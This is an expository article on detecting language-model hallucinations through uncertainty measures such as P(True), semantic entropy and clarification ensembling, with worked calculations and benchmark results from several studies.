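A token's probability is the chance that a text continues with that token, so even a perfect measurement of an answer's probability would not give the chance that the answer is true. Suppose a third of the texts that answer a question about Australia's capital say "Sydney". A model that predicted those texts perfectly would give "Sydney" a probability of one third, even if its other training data clearly showed that the capital is Canberra.

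A true answer can also have a very low probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (one with divisors other than itself and 1) between 1 and 100. A model that chooses evenly among the 74 composite numbers in that range gives each a probability of 1.4%, though every one is certainly right. But a model that picks any whole number from 1 to 100 at random will also be right about three times in four, without having learned anything about composite numbers.

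In early tests of T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the models' answer probabilities were not calibrated, which made them a poor guide to correctness.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got much better results by changing the form of the question. Each prompt listed several answers labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the labels. Each label was a single token, so the length and wording of the answers no longer affected the result. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning from human feedback.

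In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. But a model can do well at this task by comparing the listed options, without indicating whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model gave that option too little probability, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

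They therefore gave the model a question with one proposed answer at a time, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label for "true". When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

For open questions, the researchers sampled an answer from the model and then asked the model whether it was true. This task was harder, and without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration became reasonable. Adding five of the model's sampled answers to the prompt as "brainstormed ideas" improved results on short questions but helped less with code and mathematics. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's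 answers in general.

With P(True), different wordings of an answer don't split the probability between them, since "Washington" and "George Washington" can both be true. But P(True) is still a prediction of text. Kadavath and colleagues describe the question as being about what people accept as true, so a misconception that most texts repeat could get a high P(True).

### How to calculate semantic entropy

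Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers a different solution to the wording problem. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same prompt, usually ten, and record their probabilities.
2. Take two answers and use a language model to test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. The test includes the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim.
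3. Put the answers in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they add up to one.
5. Calculate the entropy of the totals.

If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace the total in step 4. This version is called discrete semantic entropy.

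Suppose someone asks ten times where a composer was born. Six answers name Vienna in various wordings, three name Salzburg and one names Linz. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would also give 2.30 nats, even if they all meant the same thing.

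Papers differ in how they calculate the last step. Kuhn and colleagues take a plain average of −ln p over the groups, and Kang and colleagues repeat their formula. Counting each of these three groups once, it gives 1.34. The 2024 version of the method weights each group by its probability, as in the calculation above. Engineers therefore cannot use a threshold set for one version with the other.

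### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available models. They used about 8,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, each about a passage that the model can read. They drew ten answers to each question. These results are for the largest OPT model they used, which has 30 billion parameters.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
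|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings when correct | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings when wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On both datasets, semantic entropy predicted errors better than the entropy of the strings (with or without length normalization), the average word overlap between samples, and P(True). The comparison may have been unfair to P(True), because Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller model and fewer solved examples than its inventors had. On TriviaQA, just counting the meanings worked nearly as well as semantic entropy.

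On TriviaQA, semantic entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures made the samples too similar, and higher ones made them less accurate.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature* the next year, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact, and the researchers tried to detect only one kind, which they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another draw may give a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

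They tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 questions for each of the 30 combinations. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes with them. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty, and another at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best answer. GPT-4 then judged whether the best answer matched the reference.

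Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the length-normalized strings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

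These scores count every error, including consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and semantic entropy also rises when a question has several right answers.

They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 claims from them, 45 of which they found to be false. For each claim, a program wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Regenerating whole sentences would not have worked, because a new sentence might describe the person's family instead of their career. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, counting the original claim as a fourth answer to each. This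 score detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The researchers found that most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

### Comparisons on newer models

Later studies of trivia questions report similar figures. Kang and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and found an AUROC of 0.799 with Llama 3 8B and 0.813 with GPT-4o-mini. Its AUROC was lower on school mathematics, at 0.699 and 0.735 respectively. P(True) reached 0.833 on the same mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini.

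The method does much worse in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets and four main models. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets. SelfCheckGPT, in the last row, checks whether the other samples support or contradict the answer being tested.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
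|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

Perplexity needs only one answer, yet it beat semantic entropy with every model. On mathematics, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52.

Several differences from the *Nature* study could explain this. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten. Their question-answering datasets include multiple-choice tests and questions that come with a passage, where a model may give the same answer every time whether it is right or wrong. They did not test which difference matters most. The smaller number of samples cannot be the whole explanation, because SelfCheckGPT also used five and did better with all four models. SelfCheckGPT has the advantage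 of scoring the particular answer under test. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it would treat the six "Vienna" answers and the single "Linz" answer as equally doubtful.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, usually with ten samples per question. It compared standard semantic entropy with two other measures calculated from the same samples.

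Von Neumann entropy uses a similarity score for each pair of answers instead of sorting the answers into groups. It puts the scores in a matrix, scales the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to one, and computes their entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 nats for identical answers (s = 1), 0.20 nats for s = 0.9, and 0.69 nats for unrelated answers (s = 0).

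TopK ignores what the answers mean. It adds the average token entropy of the answers to the variance of their average log-probabilities, so it rises if the model generates some answers with much more confidence than others. These are the AUROC scores for GPT-5.4.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
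| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

No measure was best on all seven datasets. Each dataset has only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the confidence interval of the best measure overlaps that of at least one other. Still, semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of the datasets, so its 2024 results may not carry over to a newer model or another kind of question.

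### When the grouping is wrong

Semantic entropy depends on sorting the answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand and found it was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Some errors come from the definition of a group. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups. If ten answers split evenly this way, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, although none of them contradicts another.

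For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes the BSkyB case but can group answers that contradict each other. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first and the program compares each later answer only with the first member of the group, all three will end up together.

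Pawar and colleagues' cheque results seem to show such an error on a large scale. They grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two amounts that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, but Von Neumann entropy reached 0.774 with the same samples and similarity scores. The samples must therefore have differed in a useful way that the grouping cut-off hid. A graded measure avoids the cut-off but is not reliably better. On the financial summaries, Von Neumann entropy scored 0.750 with GPT-5.4 but only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini.

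Another approach groups the samples by their relation to one claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the three proportions. If the claim is that BSkyB launched the service in 1998, both kinds of answer support it and the entropy is zero. But the entropy is also zero if all 25 answers contradict the claim, so anyone using this score should also check which group the answers fall into.

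### Answers that ten samples miss

An answer with a 5% probability has a 0.95¹⁰ (about 60%) chance of not appearing in ten samples. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the other 95% of the probability belongs to a single meaning, the true semantic entropy is 0.20 nats, but an estimate from ten samples will usually be zero.

Token probabilities can show from a single sample that a model's answers vary little. If the sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, all other answers together have at most 0.05. This bound is rarely useful for long answers, because each wording has a low probability.

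McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete method underestimates entropy on average with the usual number of samples. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from how many they have seen only once.

In the example of the composer's birthplace, one of the three meanings appears once in ten samples. The Good–Turing formula therefore estimates that the observed meanings account for 1 − 1/10, or 90%, of the total probability. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.33 meanings. The Chao–Shen formula multiplies the observed shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.9, then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear at least once in ten samples.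 This gives the most extra weight to rare meanings and raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

Good–Turing fails if all ten answers have different meanings, because it then estimates that they cover 0% of the total. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on graded entailment scores between the answers, and use whichever is larger. They tested this hybrid with five models and four datasets, taking the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the hybrid had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected method in all 20 combinations. For Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, which may have many right answers, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The estimated number of meanings was also one of the best signals for flagging wrong answers.

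The correction has no effect unless the answers show some sign of disagreement. If all ten answers fall into one group, no meaning appears exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates that nothing is missing and the entropy remains zero. The hybrid can exceed zero only if the entailment scores suggest more than one meaning. In Pawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4, the hybrid's AUROC was always within 0.025 of that of standard semantic entropy.

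### The same wrong answer every time

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the only group has a share of 1 and the entropy is −ln 1, or zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with consistent errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data.

Estimates of how often a model repeats the same hallucination vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Pawar and colleagues found that the model's answers fell into a single group for anywhere from 39% of hallucinated answers (on ambiguous questions) to 99% (on financial summaries). These figures overstate how often the model repeated itself, because the grouping sometimes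 failed to separate answers that differed.

An error that appears in every sample may still be detectable from the token probabilities. When all the answers fell into one group, Pawar and colleagues found that the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of their seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. They also trained a classifier on token probabilities and differences in meaning. Its AUROC was within 0.05 of the best method's in 20 of 26 comparisons, but it needs examples from the same kind of task, labeled right or wrong.

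*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives a reason to look at token probabilities even when the final answer is wrong. Across nine models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 at the deciding step in between 16% and 47% of hallucinated outputs. In the majority of cases, its probability was lower.

Ten samples from one prompt describe only the distribution for that wording, so another way to test a repeated answer is to change the prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies wrong answers by how the model responds when the question is reworded without adding a hint. It calls an error a semantic illusion if at least one rewording produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if every version produces a wrong answer and none produces an admission of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the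 opposite sense, for errors that change from one sample to the next, so reported rates of confabulation may not refer to the same thing.

Sorting errors this way requires knowing the right answer. Without it, a user can only see whether rewording the question changes the model's answer. Self-Detection, a method in the survey by Kang and colleagues, rewords each question five times, groups the answers and calculates their entropy. For Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.780 on TriviaQA and 0.556 on school mathematics, compared with 0.799 and 0.699 for semantic entropy. Rewording may catch some errors that repeated sampling misses, but replacing repeated sampling with it did not improve results on either dataset.

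*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes changing the model instead. One version trains it on several answers to each question that differ in wording but agree in meaning. Another trains it to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The aim is to make the model vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that wrong answers produce more disagreement. New wordings of the same wrong answer would leave semantic entropy at zero, so the training helps only if it makes the model's wrong answers vary in meaning more than its right ones. The training also changes the distribution the engineer set out to measure.

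## Separate missing knowledge from several right answers

A model's sampling distribution can spread over several answers because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation from that distribution alone can distinguish these two cases, even if the distribution is measured exactly and every answer is grouped correctly. They also tested common uncertainty scores on questions with several right answers and found that the scores lost most of their usefulness.

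### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

The argument starts from Tomov and colleagues' division of cross-entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The cross-entropy of the reference distribution p* and the model's distribution p is the average of −log p(y) when the answers y come from p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) log p(y).

Since log p(y) = log p*(y) − log(p*(y)/p(y)), the sum splits in two:

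−Σ p*(y) log p*(y) + Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The aleatoric part, H(p*), does not depend on the model, so a better model can lower only the KL divergence. This section uses natural logarithms, so the units are nats.

If a question has one right answer, p* gives it a probability of 1. The entropy of p* is then zero, and the divergence reduces to −log p(right answer). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 0.5 has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

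Their first theorem is that high entropy forces a high divergence on such questions. A widely spread distribution cannot give a high probability to any single answer, and the right answer is no exception. Let α be the highest probability that one of K answers can have when the entropy is at least δ. The entropy is greatest when the other answers share the remaining probability equally, so α is the solution of

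−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ,

and the divergence is at least −log α. With ten possible answers and an entropy of at least 2 nats, α is 0.395, so the divergence is at least 0.93 nats. This holds for any model.

Low entropy gives a weaker assurance, because a model may put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. If the entropy is at most 0.5 nats, the most probable answer has a probability of at least 0.8. If that answer is right, the divergence is at most −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.2, and the divergence is at least 1.61 nats.

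The second theorem limits how often the bad case can happen. Each confident error adds so much divergence that a model with a low average divergence cannot make many of them. Write L for the average divergence over all questions and q for the share of questions with low entropy. The favourite answer is wrong on at most L/(1.61 × q) of the low-entropy questions. If L is 0.2 nats and q is 80%, this limit is 16%, so at least 84% of the low-entropy questions have a divergence of 0.22 nats or less.

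That guarantee depends on which questions people ask. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Average entropy was low for right answers (0.060) and not much higher for wrong ones (0.115). When a model confidently repeats popular mistakes, its average divergence is high, so the second theorem guarantees very little.

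### Why no score works when several answers may be right

When there are two possible answers, the fair coin and the joke-shop coin show that no score calculated from the forecast alone can separate missing knowledge from several right answers. A forecast of 0.5 for each side has a divergence of zero for the fair coin and log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the joke-shop coin, but any such score is the same for both.

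The general proof is nearly as short. For any distribution p over K answers, consider two possible truths:

- The reference distribution may be p itself. The divergence is then zero.
- The only right answer may be the one to which p gives the least probability. The K probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/K, and the divergence is at least log K.

Every function of p, including entropy and the probability of the most likely answer, has the same value under both truths. The proof already assumes that p is known exactly, so drawing more samples or grouping them better would not help tell the two truths apart.

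Some knowledge of the truth would help, though. The next table shows the divergence, in nats, for three distributions over two answers.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Only the first is right | Both are right, equally often | Only the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

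If only the first answer is right, the divergence falls as the entropy falls. If both are right equally often, the divergence rises as the entropy falls, so a confident model is more worrying. Tomov and colleagues make this point in an appendix. Entropy would be informative on questions with one right answer or with answers known to be evenly spread, but only if an engineer knows which kind she has.

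Comparing several models does not avoid the problem. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model cannot exceed the entropy of the models' average prediction. So when a question has one right answer, high mutual information means the average diverges widely from the true distribution. But if there are several right answers, the average may equal the true distribution no matter how much the models disagree.

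The proof covers only the worst case. How often entropy misleads people in practice depends on the mix of questions.

### The test with MAQA* and AmbigQA*

To measure the divergence on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed a reference distribution for each question. They began with two existing datasets. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 clear questions, each with more than one right answer. AmbigQA (2020) contains real search queries, many of them ambiguous.

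GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picked out a keyword. The researchers then searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for ones containing both the keyword and one of the right answers, and used an entailment model to check that each passage stated the fact. Each answer's share of the count became its probability. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. They dropped questions where any right answer had a count of zero. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

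They tested three base models and their post-trained versions. For each question, they drew 30 answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the divergence from the reference distribution, giving a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that did not appear. They then measured each uncertainty score's concordance, the chance that it ranks two questions in the same order as their divergences do. As with AUROC, a concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question, as the comparison. These are the results for semantic entropy.

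| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, post-trained | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Other scores did no better overall. SAR weights tokens and answers by how relevant they are to the meaning. Iterative prompting puts one possible answer in the prompt and measures how the next answer changes. The ensemble score is the mutual information among the three base models or among the three post-trained ones. The probes are small predictors that the researchers trained to use a model's internal activations to estimate the divergence. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result.

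| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

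The ensemble's performance fell the most, from at least as good as every probe on TriviaQA to no better than guessing on MAQA*. The only score that did not drop was the linear probe's on the Qwen base model, which was 0.65 on both datasets.

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on the new datasets as close to random, which is fair for MAQA* but too strong for AmbigQA*. When they used the Gemma base model's semantic entropy only to separate questions with a divergence above log 2 from the rest, it had an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA* and 0.56 on MAQA*. They attribute the better result to the many AmbigQA* questions whose reference distribution puts almost all its probability on one answer, an explanation that fits the theory. Within the new data, concordance fell as the entropy of the reference distribution rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many scores ranked the divergences backwards.

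Larger models made the contrast sharper. Across four sizes of Gemma 3 base model, semantic entropy improved on TriviaQA and got worse on MAQA*.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Tomov and colleagues' explanation is that small models often know none of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so a wide spread does indicate missing knowledge. Larger models know more of the right answers, so their spread more often reflects a question that has several. If that is correct, an entropy threshold that caught errors in a small model may flag good answers after an engineer upgrades to a larger one.

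### Whether frequency of mention is the right standard

All these concordance scores depend on treating an answer's share of Wikipedia mentions as its correct probability. Tomov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a perfect model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, and they cite evidence that models' answer probabilities correlate with such counts. They concede that nobody has shown that language models approach this particular distribution as data increase. Counts from two other collections of text, RedPajama and The Pile, gave similar results, so the results are probably not due to a quirk of Wikipedia. But those counts also measure how often people write something down.

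How often a drug appears in an encyclopedia may not match how often it is the right prescription. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses MAQA* alongside datasets whose reference distributions come from disagreement among human annotators. Annotator disagreement and mention counts can give different distributions for the same question, and it is not clear which one a model should match.

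The standard also penalises a model for omitting some of the right answers, which is harmless. Suppose a model is asked 30 times for one component of the fire triangle and always answers "oxygen". Every answer is right, but its divergence is 2.2 nats because it never gives "heat" or "fuel". A second model gives "heat", "fuel" and "carbon" ten times each. A third of its answers are wrong, yet its divergence is only 1.0 nats. The standard therefore attributes more than twice as much epistemic uncertainty to the first model as to the second.

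This matters most for the post-trained models. Tomov and colleagues found that these models had near-zero entropy on most questions, including questions with several right answers. In some of their low-entropy, high-divergence cases, the model is therefore probably giving one right answer reliably, which would satisfy a user who asks for one component.

The result still deserves some weight, because a study with a more ordinary standard for correct answers found a similar pattern. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) accepted an answer if it agreed with any of the reference answers. It tested six uncertainty scores on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. When a question was highly ambiguous, the error rate was about the same whether semantic entropy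 was low or high.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then gave the error predictor information about ambiguity that the sampling distribution lacks. They trained one predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. For some scores, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most doubtful answers, by more than 10 points. However, the method depends on detecting ambiguity. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy alone identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, while classifiers that read the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73.

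They also report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so Tomov and colleagues' test did not fully separate ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. This probably lowered the TriviaQA scores, which would make the real gap between the two kinds of question wider than the published one.

### Error and ignorance

A more basic problem is that divergence from the truth measures error, and someone can be ignorant without being wrong. A person who has never heard of the fire triangle might happen to guess evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen. Her divergence would be under 0.01 nats, about as low as anyone's could be, even though she knows nothing about the subject.

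To capture her ignorance, we need the definition based on her own beliefs, mutual information. The impossibility proof, which compares two truths, does not apply to that definition as it stands. But a similar argument does, if we compare two learners who make the same forecast p:

- One is certain that p is the true distribution. Her mutual information is zero.
- The other is certain that there is only one right answer, and gives each answer its probability under p of being that one. Learning the truth would remove all her uncertainty, so her mutual information equals the entropy of p.

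When p gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, these two states of belief are those of the forecasters with the fair coin and the joke-shop coin. Mixtures of the two give every value of the mutual information in between, so the forecast determines only its upper limit. The central claim, that one distribution does not show how much of its spread comes from missing knowledge, still holds under the new definition.

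When epistemic uncertainty is measured as mutual information, low entropy guarantees low epistemic uncertainty, since mutual information cannot exceed entropy. If the learner also knows that a question has one right answer, her epistemic uncertainty equals her entropy. Both guarantees are stronger than the theorems about divergence, but only because mutual information does not count confident errors.

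The choice also affects how to read the experiments. An ensemble's mutual information is meant to measure the spread of belief directly. It scored about 0.50 on MAQA*, so disagreement among the three models did not track the error of their average, but the ensemble may still have measured ignorance. Disagreement also carries some information about the individual models, because models that disagree cannot all match the truth. If we reverse the KL divergence, so that it runs from each model's distribution to the true one, its average across the models is at least their mutual information, whatever the truth is.

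The poor concordance scores are a problem under either definition for someone deciding whether to show an answer to a user, because that decision depends mainly on error. They are less informative for choosing which questions justify more research, which depends on what could still be learned.

### Ask whether a precise question removes the spread

When the variety comes from an unclear question, an engineer can test for it by making the question clear. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a calculation:

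1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "'This country' refers to the US."
2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning.
3. The program averages the resulting distributions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts.

Write Y for the answer and C for the clarification. Then

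H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C).

The mutual information I(Y; C) is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, and Hou and colleagues interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty from ambiguity. They offer H(Y | C), the average entropy that remains after clarification, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble methods use the same formula with the two labels exchanged, so disagreement among models counts as epistemic uncertainty.

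Suppose someone asks when the series *The Office* ended, and a model answers "2013" half the time and "2003" half the time. The entropy of its answers is 0.69 nats. If the model always answers "2013" for the American version and "2003" for the British one, the mutual information between version and answer is 0.69 nats and no entropy remains, so the uncertainty came from the ambiguous question. If it still splits evenly between the two years when the question names the version, the mutual information is zero and all 0.69 nats of entropy remain.

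Hou and colleagues tested whether the mutual information could identify the AmbigQA questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous. They used GPT-3.5 to answer 200 questions and got these results.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Ensemble made by varying the solved examples in the prompt | 0.536 |
| Clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 |
| Clarifications by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
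| Clarifications from the dataset itself | 0.898 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that finding the right clarifications is the hard part. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read the relevant Wikipedia pages. On a second dataset, where the researchers made the instructions ambiguous in obvious ways, the model's own clarifications reached 0.813.

A model therefore needs knowledge to notice that a question is ambiguous, which makes the two kinds of uncertainty hard to separate. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem epistemic leakage and describes two forms. In the first, a model that knows only the American version of *The Office* may answer "2013" whether the clarified question is about the American or the British version. The mutual information and the remaining entropy are then both zero, so they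 reveal neither the question's ambiguity nor the model's error about the British version. In the second, two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads to different answers, so a clear question appears ambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues kept one set of clarifications, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, smaller models were worse than larger ones from the same family at revealing ambiguity, by up to 4.2 points of AUROC. A measure of the question's ambiguity alone would have stayed the same across models. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were also correlated, at about 0.5 in some cases. This correlation is weaker evidence, since obscure questions may be more ambiguous than familiar ones.

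They propose leaving out the answers. Their program groups the clarifications by meaning, estimates how plausible each interpretation is and calculates the entropy. Averaged over datasets of trivia questions, questions about images and database requests, this method had an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for clarification ensembling. It used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than methods that generate answers. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.715 and 0.720. These scores are also close to Hou and colleagues' result with much older models, so better models do not seem to have solved the problem of finding clarifications. Because it leaves out the answers, the method also gives no estimate of missing knowledge.

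The remaining entropy is the less well-founded of clarification ensembling's two uncertainty measures. Hou and colleagues say that it departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and that interpreting it as epistemic assumes that unclear wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the groups of answers with graded similarity scores but interprets the remaining entropy the same way.

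The assumption fails for questions like those in MAQA*. The question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" needs no clarification, yet heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. If a model gives each about equally often, nearly all of its 1.1 nats of entropy would remain after any clarification, and the method would count that entropy as missing knowledge.

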